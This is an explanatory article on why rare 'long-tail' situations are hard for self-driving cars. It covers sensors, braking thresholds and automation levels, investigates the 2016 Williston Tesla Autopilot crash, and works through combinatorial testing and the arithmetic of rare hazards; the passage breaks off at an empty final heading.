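# Why Rare Situations Are Hard for Self-Driving Cars: The White-Truck Crash and the Long Tail

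## How a self-driving car sees and decides, and what makes a situation rare

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Sensors measure the surroundings, and a computer uses the measurements to work out what is on the road and where each object is heading, then controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The best systems do this well in ordinary traffic. In February 2026, Waymo, an American company whose taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026).

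Self-driving cars have trouble with situations that hardly ever occur. Roads combine vehicles, people, weather and light in more ways than any company can record, and driving software has failed in some situations that a human would find easy. The best-known failure is the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla running Autopilot drove under a white trailer. Whether such cases will prevent self-driving or only delay it depends a good deal on how the system works, which is easiest to explain by tracing how it processes one object.

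### From a stopped van to the brakes

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h, about 28 metres per second, is approaching a delivery van stopped in its lane. Depending on the car's make, up to three kinds of sensor may detect the van.

A camera records colour and brightness, which is enough to show the van's outline, lettering and hazard lights. But *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that a flat image contains no direct measure of distance, so the software has to estimate it. Darkness and low sun degrade the image. The software can also mistake pictures for real objects. According to MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded*, engineers at the simulation company Cognata found that recognition software took cyclists printed on the back of a van for real ones.

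Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives distance and direction. The echo's shift in frequency, known as the Doppler effect, gives the speed at which the gap is closing. Fog and dust barely affect radar, and rain affects it only partly. It measures shape poorly, especially height. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* that conventional car radar has a narrow vertical field of view. It therefore has difficulty telling a van on the road from a bridge over it. Newer "4D" radar also measures height, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, still describe its returns as sparse and uneven. Both types measure speed only along the line of sight, so a lorry crossing the road directly ahead at right angles gives the same speed reading as a parked one.

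Lidar works like radar but uses laser light instead of radio waves. It produces a cloud of points that maps surfaces in three dimensions, by day or night. It cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one, and it does not detect glass. The 2025 review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* reports that heavy rain and fog degrade lidar and rates it the most expensive of the three sensors.

Because the sensors have different weaknesses, engineers combine them. Waymo (2024) fits its newest design with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, whose overlapping views reach up to 500 metres. Many ordinary cars have only a forward camera and a forward radar.

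Perception is the part of the system that turns these readings into objects, positions and speeds. With radar, the software picks out single points, groups those that seem to belong to one object, then tracks each group over time. Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors into one judgement. For instance, Waymo's software matches each lidar distance to the corresponding pixels in a camera image, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. If all goes well, the system records the van as a stationary vehicle 90 metres ahead in the car's lane.

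The car next predicts what the vehicles around it will do. A van with its hazard lights on will probably stay put, while a van at the back of a queue will move off when the queue does, and a door could open on either. The car then plans a path and a speed, in this case braking behind the van or changing lanes, and carries out the plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component handles both prediction and planning, and a separate layer of software checks each proposed path.

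Engineers used to build these stages as separate programs, with many handwritten rules. Tesla and the British company Wayve now favour one large network that handles the whole task. Waymo keeps a few large components but trains them together. Perception, prediction and planning are still useful names for the work, even where the code doesn't separate them.

### Learning from labelled examples

A self-driving car's software learns what a van looks like from labeled images, not from a written description. Engineers collect a great many images, and people draw a box around each vehicle, pedestrian and sign and label it. A neural network, which is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in an image and produces a score for each possible label. At first the scores are meaningless. For each training image, a program measures the error between the scores and the human label,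 then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After enough corrections, the network gives "van" a high score for vans much like the ones in the training images.

A network can also learn driving behaviour from examples. In imitation learning, the network proposes an action for a recorded situation, and training adjusts the network to bring its proposals closer to what the human driver did.

Training corrects the network only on the examples it is given. The network still returns an answer for any other case, and that answer may be right if the case is similar enough to the examples. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman pictures training data as two clusters of dots, one from dry days and one from wet. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls in the gap between them, and the network may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen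 or flooded road lies far from both clusters, so training gives the network no basis for responding to it.

Gaps in the training data can be unexpected. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training images had apparently included no rain or construction sites, where people often wear yellow.

Engineers also can't rely on the network to indicate when it doesn't recognize an object. Many recognition models divide a fixed total of confidence among the labels they have, including "background", so an unfamiliar object is either labeled as a familiar one or treated as background. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases.

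### The braking threshold

Someone has to choose how high the score must be before the car brakes. Lowering that threshold makes the car brake needlessly more often, while raising it makes the car more likely to miss a real obstacle.

Suppose the software scores each object ahead from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be an obstacle, and the car brakes for anything that scores above a threshold. The van, half lost in glare, scores 0.55, and a steel sign gantry seen across a dip in the road scores 0.50. With the threshold at 0.60, the car hits the van. With the threshold at 0.45, it brakes hard for the gantry on an open motorway. A threshold of 0.52 happens to get both right, but the next van may score 0.40 and the next gantry 0.70, and no threshold works for all four. Better sensors and training separate the two groups of scores, while moving the threshold only trades missed dangers for false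 braking (braking for something harmless).

The trade-off gets worse when real obstacles are rare. If a car passes 10,000 harmless gantries, bridges and parked vehicles for every object that blocks its lane, software that mistakes one in a thousand harmless objects for an obstacle will brake unnecessarily ten times for each real one.

False braking is also dangerous, because the driver behind does not expect it. US regulators investigating nearly 3 million Hondas had received 1,294 complaints of cars braking with nothing in their path, and reports of 47 crashes and 112 injuries, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. Overhead structures are a known trigger. Scholtes and Eckstein cite recorded drives from the company comma.ai in which such structures set off two out of ten automatic braking events where the human had not intervened.

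Designers have often responded by discounting stationary objects. Scholtes and Eckstein write that radar detects these objects well, but the software often discards their echoes, especially from anything it has not previously tracked in motion, so that the car will not brake for bridges. In *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a manual page for a 2018 model, Volvo warns that above about 30 km/h the cruise control will ignore a stationary vehicle revealed when the car in front moves away. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control*, from the manual for a 2027 model, lists stopped vehicles among the things the sensor "cannot detect". These warnings concern cruise control, and a car may have a separate emergency function that does react. Still, engineers have deliberately given less weight to stationary objects, including the stopped van, which hardly any attentive driver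 would miss.

That emergency function is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. A US rule of May 2024 requires AEB to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. This requirement covers only vehicles facing the same way in the same lane, not a lorry crossing the road. Even this narrower task has proved hard. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. It cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

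### Who is driving, and where

The term "self-driving" is used both for cars whose driver must notice the van and for cars that must detect it themselves. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard source for these distinctions, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Two of these levels matter most here.

At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible for whatever the software does not recognise. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system does all the driving within stated limits and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) falls outside these levels because it intervenes only briefly and does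 not drive the car.

The manufacturer assigns the level, which determines who is responsible for what, not how well the software drives. When a Level 2 car hits a stopped van, both safeguards have failed: the software and the person supervising it. A Level 4 car has no such person on board. Most of the famous crashes, including Williston, involved driver assistance, but most claims that self-driving has arrived, or never will, are about driverless operation. Evidence about one should be applied to the other only with care.

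The "stated limits" are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds, times of day and weather for which a manufacturer designs a system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Level 4 is fairly easy in a narrow enough domain, and driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed tracks for decades. It is harder on an open city street in the rain. Under the standard, Level 3 and Level 4 systems are also supposed to monitor their limits and operate only within them. Level 2 systems are not, so a driver can in principle switch one on in places its designers never intended.

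### What makes a situation rare

Engineers describe the variety of the road with a handful of terms that are easy to run together.

The state space is the set of all situations a driving system could meet, each defined by a combination of values for many factors. A van at noon on a dry road is one point in that space, and the same van at dusk in the rain, with its rear doors open and a man climbing out, is another. The number of points grows very fast as more factors are added.

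A system's training distribution is the mix of situations its training data came from, including how often each one occurs. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything well represented in that mix. For example, a flooded street is out-of-distribution for a system trained only on dry and rainy streets.

An edge case is an unusual situation that a system may handle badly. One of Koopman's examples is a student on a street corner wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. Koopman insists that "unusual" must mean unusual in the training data, not unusual to people. An ice cream van is a familiar sight, but it may be an edge case in January if all the ice cream vans in the data appeared in summer. He also counts every mistake by a car in working order as an edge case by definition. That seems too broad, because calling a mistake an edge case would then do nothing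 to explain it.

The long tail, or heavy tail, is a very large number of types of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman's examples from his own experience include kitchen chairs used to reserve parking spaces, streets closed for a foot race, Halloween, and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. A car may go months without encountering any one of these, but a large fleet will encounter situations like them all the time.

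Situations in the long tail are rare, but they are still a normal part of driving. Spilled sand that makes a dry road slippery is one example, and a company could sample the right roads in the right proportions and still never record it. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets, a fair sample that will almost certainly not contain the grand prize. Some edge cases involve only things found in any decent training set, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, and are difficult because of how those things combine.

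### Three ways of failing

When a car does hit something, or stops dead for no reason, the fault can lie at different points between sensor and brake.

The system may not detect an object, such as the people in yellow clothing in Koopman's example or a stationary van whose radar echoes the software has discarded. The planner then chooses a path as if the road were empty.

The system may detect an object but give it the wrong label, position or speed. The cyclists printed on the back of a van are one example. In another, harmless example from SAE International, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag.

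The system may also identify everything correctly and choose the wrong action. At a permanent stop sign, a car should stop, wait for anyone crossing, and then go, but when a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Software that correctly recognises both the worker and the sign can still drive into the roadworks.

These faults need different remedies. More labelled pictures of people in yellow may fix a missed detection, but they will not teach a car what a road worker wants. Engineers can more easily tell which fault occurred if the system produces a list of objects as an intermediate step, as Waymo's does, because they can check whether the van was on it. A single network that runs from camera to steering may not produce such a list.

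## The white trailer at Williston in 2016: what the car's sensors did

Investigators of the Williston crash had a second-by-second log of the car's speed and steering, but no image of the trailer from the car's camera. The car was a 2015 Tesla Model S. Its Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver was still responsible for watching the road. NHTSA, the US agency that regulates car safety, examined whether the car had a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, looked for the cause of the collision. Both agencies found that engineers had not designed the braking system for a vehicle crossing the road, and neither named the trailer's colour as a cause.

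### The last two minutes

On Saturday 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane rural road with a wide median. At 4:34 p.m. he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph over the limit. That was his last recorded action, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). He did not brake, steer or change a setting for the next 1 minute 51 seconds.

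An oncoming lorry with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer turned left across Brown's side of the road. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) gives a measured height of 103 cm for the trailer's lower edge, roughly level with the base of the car's windscreen. The trailer tore off the roof but slowed the car by only about 10 mph, and the airbags did not fire until the car hit a utility pole about eight seconds later. Brown died of head injuries, and the lorry driver was unhurt.

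The car had a forward collision warning, which sounds a chime and shows a red icon, and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Both were switched on, but neither activated. The car was traveling at 74.1 mph ten seconds before impact and 73.9 mph one second before.

An attentive driver would have had time to stop. In December, NHTSA's investigator returned with a saloon car and a lorry, parked the lorry in the median, and marked the point at which a driver coming over the low hill to the west could see the whole lorry and the junction. It was about 240 metres from the point of impact, or 7.25 seconds at Brown's speed. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report of its defect investigation, gives a figure of at least seven seconds. NTSB used the profile of the road to calculate a maximum of 10.4 seconds, counting from the moment a line of sight opened over the crest. A driver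 who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 120 metres, half the distance the investigator measured.

The lorry was in Brown's lane for much less time than that. The car struck it about 45 feet behind the front of the tractor. NHTSA's investigator estimated that the lorry was then moving at 15 to 18 mph, assuming it had started from a standstill in the median. On those figures, the front of the lorry entered Brown's lane only two or three seconds before the collision, when the car was about 65 to 100 metres away. A hard stop from 74 mph takes about 70 metres. A person could see the turn begin and slow down early, but a system that waited until something blocked the lane would have had to react almost at once.

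### Tesla's explanation and its supplier's

The crash became public on 30 June 2016, when Tesla disclosed that NHTSA had opened an investigation. In a blog post that The Next Web (2016) quoted the same day, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". Tesla also blamed the trailer's height, its position across the road and what the company called extremely rare circumstances.

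This explanation covered the camera but not the radar, which does not depend on colour or daylight. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the radar's behaviour in a Twitter post, which the electric-car news site Electrek reproduced. He wrote that radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking.

The next day Tesla told Electrek that since January 2016 Autopilot had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the "ground plane" (the continuous surface of the road ahead) in the car's path, as long as the radar gave a consistent signal. Tesla said that at Williston the trailer's high white side, combined with a radar echo much like that of an overhead sign, had prevented automatic braking.

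The radar half of this is plausible, because conventional car radar handles height and crossing traffic poorly. A trailer stretched across the lane with a metre of air beneath it is shaped much like a sign gantry, so software that discounts gantries will tend to discount the trailer too.

Mobileye, the Israeli company that made the chip behind Tesla's camera, gave a simpler explanation. Its spokesman, Dan Galves, told Electrek that AEB systems at the time were built to avoid rear-end collisions, not to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash* later presented both companies' accounts together.

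Tesla and Mobileye each had a commercial reason to prefer its own version. In Tesla's version, a capable system met a freak combination of light and geometry, while Mobileye held that it had never promised its product would handle the situation, so any fault lay in how Tesla had used it. By September the dispute was public, and Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, accused Tesla of "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016).

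*Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot 'Blind Spot'* (Morris, 2016) reported a suggestion by the motoring journalist Jason Torchinsky that the radar sat too low in the car's nose to detect a high trailer. In Utah, an empty Model S moving itself forward at low speed had run its windscreen into the overhanging tail of a trailer. The theory fits that crash better than the one at Williston. A radar half a metre above the road, with a beam that spreads upwards by only three degrees, covers the height of the trailer's lower edge at distances of about ten metres or more. The Williston trailer was well beyond ten metres away until the last third of a second before impact. Neither agency adopted the theory, and Tesla assumed in its account that the radar did receive an echo.

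### Two sensors that had to agree

The official reports make it possible to follow the braking decision step by step.

The car had fewer sensors than a typical driverless taxi. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) lists a Bosch radar behind the front grille, with a range of up to 525 feet (160 metres) in ideal conditions, and one black-and-white camera behind the windscreen. Twelve ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers detected slow-moving objects close to the car and were no use at 74 mph. Mobileye's processor analysed the camera images and combined the results with the radar data.

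NHTSA found that the car would brake by itself only if both its camera and radar systems reported a threat. Designers choose a rule like this to reduce false braking, but it also makes the system miss more real obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor detects 95 of every 100 real obstacles and raises a false alarm for one in 100 harmless objects. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless objects. But the pair detects only about 90 of every 100 real obstacles, because a miss by either sensor prevents braking. If one sensor hardly ever registers a certain kind of obstacle, the combined system will hardly ever brake for it, however good the other sensor is.

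Both of the car's sensors had a weakness at Williston. The camera's chip, the EyeQ3, identified vehicles using a large set of images of vehicles seen from behind. This suited a product meant to prevent rear-end collisions, since the vehicle ahead in the lane is nearly always seen from behind. But the side of a trailer is a long blank panel with a gap below it and wheels only towards the ends. NHTSA concluded that such an image would not be a "true" target for the chip. The image was out-of-distribution in the strict sense, although any driver would recognise it.

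The radar was designed to pick out vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The lorry was crossing the Tesla's path, so its motion did not fit that pattern.

The car still had one way to brake for a trailer it did not recognise. NTSB explains that with cruise control on, as it was, the software could respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. This appears to be the feature Tesla had described as a response to any interruption of the ground plane. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* contrasts it with Mobileye's own software, which could not yet deal with the sides of vehicles. Tesla also told Electrek that AEB was a last resort and would not brake while the driver could still steer clear.

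The fallback did not work either. The NTSB found no sign in the car's data that the system had registered the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The data do not show why. The car saved camera images only when a collision warning or emergency braking triggered a recording, which consisted of eight frames taken one second apart. Nothing triggered a recording at Williston, and the images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. Tesla's statement about the trailer's white side is therefore an inference, because there are no saved images showing how the trailer looked to the camera.

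### A gap in every manufacturer's system

NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers whether their automatic emergency braking systems could brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. None had designed a system to do this in any car up to the 2016 model year.

Engineers had known about the gap for years. Between 2007 and 2011 a research partnership of carmakers, backed by NHTSA, developed tests for automatic braking. The tests for rear-end collisions worked, but when the researchers ran a target across the car's path, the systems usually recognised it "very late or not at all". The target was in view only briefly, and the events leading up to such a crash were hard to predict. The researchers also feared that braking for crossing vehicles would cause more false braking. At an ordinary junction, many vehicles head towards the car's path and then stop. Braking for all of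 them would be intolerable, so a system would have to wait until it was sure a vehicle would not stop, and by then it would often be too late.

After the crash, NHTSA ran track tests with a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed its path or turned across it. These tests are the best evidence about Williston because they produced the same failure in another make of car, without a white trailer or the Florida sky. They also took place months after Tesla had introduced its response to unrecognised objects, which evidently did not fix the problem.

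In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, but it added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The braking system had performed as its engineers intended, but they had not designed it to handle a truck turning across the road.

Tesla's phrase "extremely rare circumstances" is therefore only partly fair. It is unusual for a trailer high enough to pass over the bonnet to cross at a moment when neither driver reacts, but vehicles crossing the road are common. Junction crashes made up 36 per cent of all US crashes in a study that NTSB cites. Another study, which estimated the cost of different kinds of crash involving heavy lorries, ranked straight crossing paths at junctions without signals second of 17 types, at $3.8 billion a year. The same Florida junction had eight recorded crashes between 2012 and 2016. In one of them, after Brown's,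 another person died when an oncoming vehicle struck one entering from the side road. Yet this everyday hazard was rare in the camera's training images and absent from the braking system's specification.

### How much the white side could have mattered

The evidence about light does not favour Tesla's explanation, but it does not rule it out. The weather was clear, and the afternoon sun was high behind Brown's car and lit the side of the trailer facing him. A driver heading west behind the lorry, facing the sun, told investigators that glare was not a problem.

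However, glare is light shining into the lens, while low contrast means that two neighbouring surfaces are about equally bright, as a sunlit white panel and the pale sky behind it may be. The camera recorded only brightness, so a difference in tint between a white trailer and a blue sky would not have helped. The camera unit could report faults such as poor contrast or sun blindness, and NTSB's timeline places the first fault message at the collision itself. That is slight evidence against a general problem with the picture, but little evidence about the trailer's outline, because a picture can be sharp everywhere except along one edge.

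The slope of the road is a better reason for doubt. The highway ran downhill to the junction at a little over 2 per cent. When the car was 100 metres away, three seconds before the impact, it was still about two metres above the junction. Its camera, another 1.2 or 1.3 metres up, was higher than most of the trailer's side, which ran from one metre above the road to roughly four. From there, only a strip at the top of the white panel would have stood against the sky, and the rest would have stood against the road and the land beyond. The sky filled more of the background as the car came closer, but by then it was too late to stop. This rough reconstruction assumes fairly level ground to the east, which NTSB's description of the highway supports. It suggests that a bright sky was at most part of the background while braking could still have prevented the crash.

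Even if the camera did lose the white trailer in the glow, the car would probably have hit a trailer of any other colour too. The chip had no basis for classifying a trailer seen from the side as a vehicle. If the trailer had been dark red, the camera might have registered a large unclassified object blocking the road, which would have met half of the fallback's requirement. But the radar would also have had to confirm the object, and by Musk's own account it was discarding echoes of that kind. Low contrast may have removed the last small chance of braking.

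### Two drivers and a permissive design

NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way first, a detail most retellings leave out. Police cited him for it. He refused to speak to NTSB, and his accounts to reporters varied. He told NHTSA's investigator that he had stopped in the median, started to turn, then noticed the Tesla coming over the hill and judged that he had time. A blood test showed that he had used cannabis at some point before the crash, but NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

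The other half of the probable cause was Brown's inattention, which NTSB attributed to overreliance on the automation. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a visual warning seven times, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime. Each time, he touched the wheel for a few seconds, which reset the sequence. At highway speed, the software could allow up to five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning. It measured only the turning force on the wheel, so it could not detect whether he was looking at the road.

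What Brown was doing instead is unknown. Press reports that he was watching a film were based on the lorry driver's claim and on a portable DVD player that police had supposedly found. NHTSA's investigator found no DVD player or discs. The car contained a laptop, probably held in a mount by the passenger seat, and Brown's injuries indicated that his head was turned to the right. The investigator thought this was consistent with distraction but drew no conclusion about its source.

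The NTSB also found that Brown's use of Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of its limits, but this may be too simple. He knew in general that Autopilot could fail. Under one of his own videos, in a comment that Electrek reprinted, he had warned against "getting someone too comfortable" and mentioned the hardware's "blind spots". It is unclear whether he knew that Autopilot might not brake for a lorry crossing the road. BMW's manual stated that the company's cruise control did not slow for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a handful of situations in which its system might miss a vehicle, followed by a broad warning that there were others.

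The NTSB judged that Autopilot's design also contributed to the crash, because it let Brown disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. The manual said that automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, meaning roads where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses. An inability to detect crossing vehicles matters much less on such roads. US-27A had junctions and private driveways, yet the software would have accepted a cruise speed of up to 90 mph there. Tesla had told customers the conditions the system was designed for, known as its operational design domain, but had not made the car enforce them.

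The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Christopher Hart, one of its board members, said that very few owners read the manual, and that US-27A was arguably a highway anyway. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel and began to lock out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. Tesla did not confine Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic, and in 2019 a Model 3 struck the side of another semitrailer at Delray Beach, Florida, a crash the NTSB also investigated.

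### Where the snow came from

The Williston crash happened in Florida in May, on a dry road, at 27 °C. People sometimes retell it as the story of a self-driving car that could not tell a white truck from snow, but no documented crash fits that description.

The snow version probably grew out of Tesla's blog post. The trailer's white side against the bright sky was the easiest to picture of the circumstances the post listed, and news reports led with it. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported that the camera had failed to distinguish the white vehicle from the sky, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking quoted the same line from the post. Robohub's *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot* (2016) pointed out on the first day that a truck crossing a highway was also an unusual situation for the system. Popular versions later dropped that half of the explanation,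 perhaps because it takes longer to tell. Once the story was about a white truck against a white background, snow was an obvious detail to add.

Self-driving cars also had a separate problem with snow, mainly because it hid the lane markings. In February 2016, shortly before the crash, Claims Journal's *Robot Cars Succumb to Snow Blindness as Driving Lanes Disappear* described how Volvo, Google and Ford were trying to deal with it. Ryan Eustice, a University of Michigan engineer working with Ford, called a car that could drive nationwide in all weather "still the Holy Grail". People retelling the story of the white trailer may have merged it with the snow problem, although no source records this.

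A white trailer crossing in front of a snowfield would be harder for a camera to pick out than the trailer at Williston was. The asphalt below and beyond that trailer was dark, and snow would remove much of that contrast too. A matching background would matter far less to radar and lidar, though falling snow could interfere with lidar. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *The Future of Mobility* notes that programs that track cars and pedestrians well in sunshine may struggle when vehicles carry piles of snow or people are bundled up in heavy clothing. Researchers have since measured in laboratory tests how much an unfamiliar background or a coating of snow disrupts image recognition. At Williston, though, a clearer view of the trailer could not have done much good unless the car also had software that braked for crossing vehicles.

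## Counting the situations: combinations, rare events and test miles

In the mid-2010s, developers planned to make self-driving cars safe mainly through extensive test driving. Test drivers would encounter situations the software handled wrongly, engineers would correct the software for each one, and developers would judge from the accumulated miles when the cars were ready for the public. Koopman describes this as a belief that enough data would eventually capture every edge case. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. Developers were presenting test-driving data to Congress.

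*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports Google's figures and concludes that no developer can "drive their way to safety". The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published it a month before the Williston crash. Its calculation is about deaths, which are so rare per mile that a test fleet can hardly measure how often they happen. Separate calculations about combinations and rare hazards are also evidence against trying to reach safety by test driving.

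### More combinations than anyone can try

Suppose an engineer describes a road scene with 20 factors, each of which can take only five values. The factors might include the weather, the light, the road surface, and the type, colour and direction of the nearest vehicle. There are 5^20 possible situations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A tester who tried one every second would need three million years to try them all. Real scenes have more factors, and each additional factor with five values multiplies the total by five.

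Small groups of factors are far more manageable. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. They also form 1,140 groups of three, each with 125 combinations, for a total of 142,500. A single test of a complete situation covers one combination for each of the 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

Software testers use this in combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing. They choose a number t, then have a program build a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a control panel with 34 on-off switches. The panel has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 are enough for any four.

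The number of tests grows roughly as v^t × log n, where n is the number of factors and v the number of values each can take. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or raising t requires many. For 20 factors with six values each, slightly more than in the road example, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists a set of 6,015 tests that covers all 6.3 million four-way combinations. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, which also published the work by Kuhn and colleagues.) Testing every possible situation would take about 3.7 × 10^15 tests.

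If every failure depends on t factors or fewer, testing all the t-way combinations is "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing", according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. That condition has to be checked against real failures. In a NASA database system that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value triggered 67 per cent of failures, two values or fewer 93 per cent, and three or fewer 98 per cent. In the other systems they studied, including a web browser and medical devices, no failure needed more than six values.

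### The failures that escape

A four-way test set can miss a failure that needs six conditions at once. Suppose a car misses a trailer only when the trailer is white, stands across the road, and appears at dusk, in rain, just over a crest, with a bright sign behind it. The test set will include any four of these conditions together in at least one test, but it may never include all six. Six factors with six values each can combine in 46,656 ways. Each test covers only one of these combinations, so the 6,015 tests can cover at most 13 per cent of them. For five such factors, the limit is 77 per cent.

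Testers can raise t, but they then need many more tests. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a smartphone whose settings have 172,800 possible configurations. Covering every three-way combination of settings takes 137 tests, and covering every six-way combination takes 9,168. Running that many tests may be practical in a simulator, but it isn't with real cars on a closed track.

NIST still recommends the method for self-driving cars, partly because the alternatives are poor. Testers of aviation software have to show that every condition in the code can change the outcome of the decision it belongs to, but a neural network has no such conditions to check. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* therefore proposes measuring which combinations of inputs the tests include, and suggests covering combinations of five to seven factors.

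There is some direct evidence that this works for driving software. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of choosing tests for automated driving functions. Combinatorial testing with t = 3 found every type of fault on their list. Random testing and a search that steers towards likely failures did not find every type in every experiment. The result applies only to the listed faults in their model of the environment, so it cannot show how many factors would have to combine to cause an unknown failure on a public road.

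NIST's best-known example is less convincing. It presents the Williston crash as "a very rare four-factor combination" of a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle. This follows Tesla's account, but NHTSA's track tests suggest that one factor, the other vehicle's direction of travel, was enough to cause the failure. Even a simple set of tests would have exposed it if the values listed for that factor had included "crossing".

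The list is the weak point of the method. No choice of t helps with a factor that the engineers never wrote down, such as the yellow clothing in Koopman's example. Engineers also have to reduce continuous quantities, such as the height of the sun, to a few values, so the tests can miss a failure that occurs only between those values. Finally, someone has to work out what the car should have done in each test, which is much harder when the car hesitates at a junction than when it hits a wall.

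### Hazards that are rare one at a time

Test miles have an advantage over a list of factors because they also include situations that nobody thought of, but those situations turn up slowly.

If there were 10,000 types of hazard and a car met each type once in 100 million miles, it would meet a hazard of some type once every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet of a few hundred taxis would then meet several a day, even though each type is rare enough to ignore on its own.

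Now suppose a company drives 100 million miles and permanently fixes each type of hazard the first time it appears. That is far enough to meet each type once on average, but by chance some types appear three or four times and others not at all. The probability that a given type has not appeared is e^−1, or about 37 per cent, so roughly 3,700 types are still unknown. A new one will appear about every 27,000 miles, compared with about every 10,000 miles at the start.

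The next stretch of testing is much more productive. After a billion miles, the chance that a given type is still unseen falls to e^−10, about 1 in 22,000. On average, less than one of the 10,000 types remains unseen. With this tail, the mid-2010s plan would work for any company that could afford to drive a billion miles.

The plan does much worse if every layer of hazards has a rarer layer behind it. Suppose that behind the first 10,000 types there are 50,000 that are each ten times rarer, then another 250,000 ten times rarer than those, and so on. Each layer causes half as many encounters as the one before, so a car meets a hazard from somewhere in the tail every 5,000 miles. The table compares how far a car would travel between new types of hazard after different amounts of testing.

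| Test miles driven | Miles between new types, 10,000 equally rare types | Miles between new types, ever rarer layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 27,000 | 7,600 |
| 1 billion | 220 million | 15,000 |
| 10 billion | Practically no new types | 30,000 |

In the layered tail, the company must drive ten times as far each time it wants to halve the rate of surprises. Only experiments can show how quickly a network's errors on rare cases fall as its training data grows.

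### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

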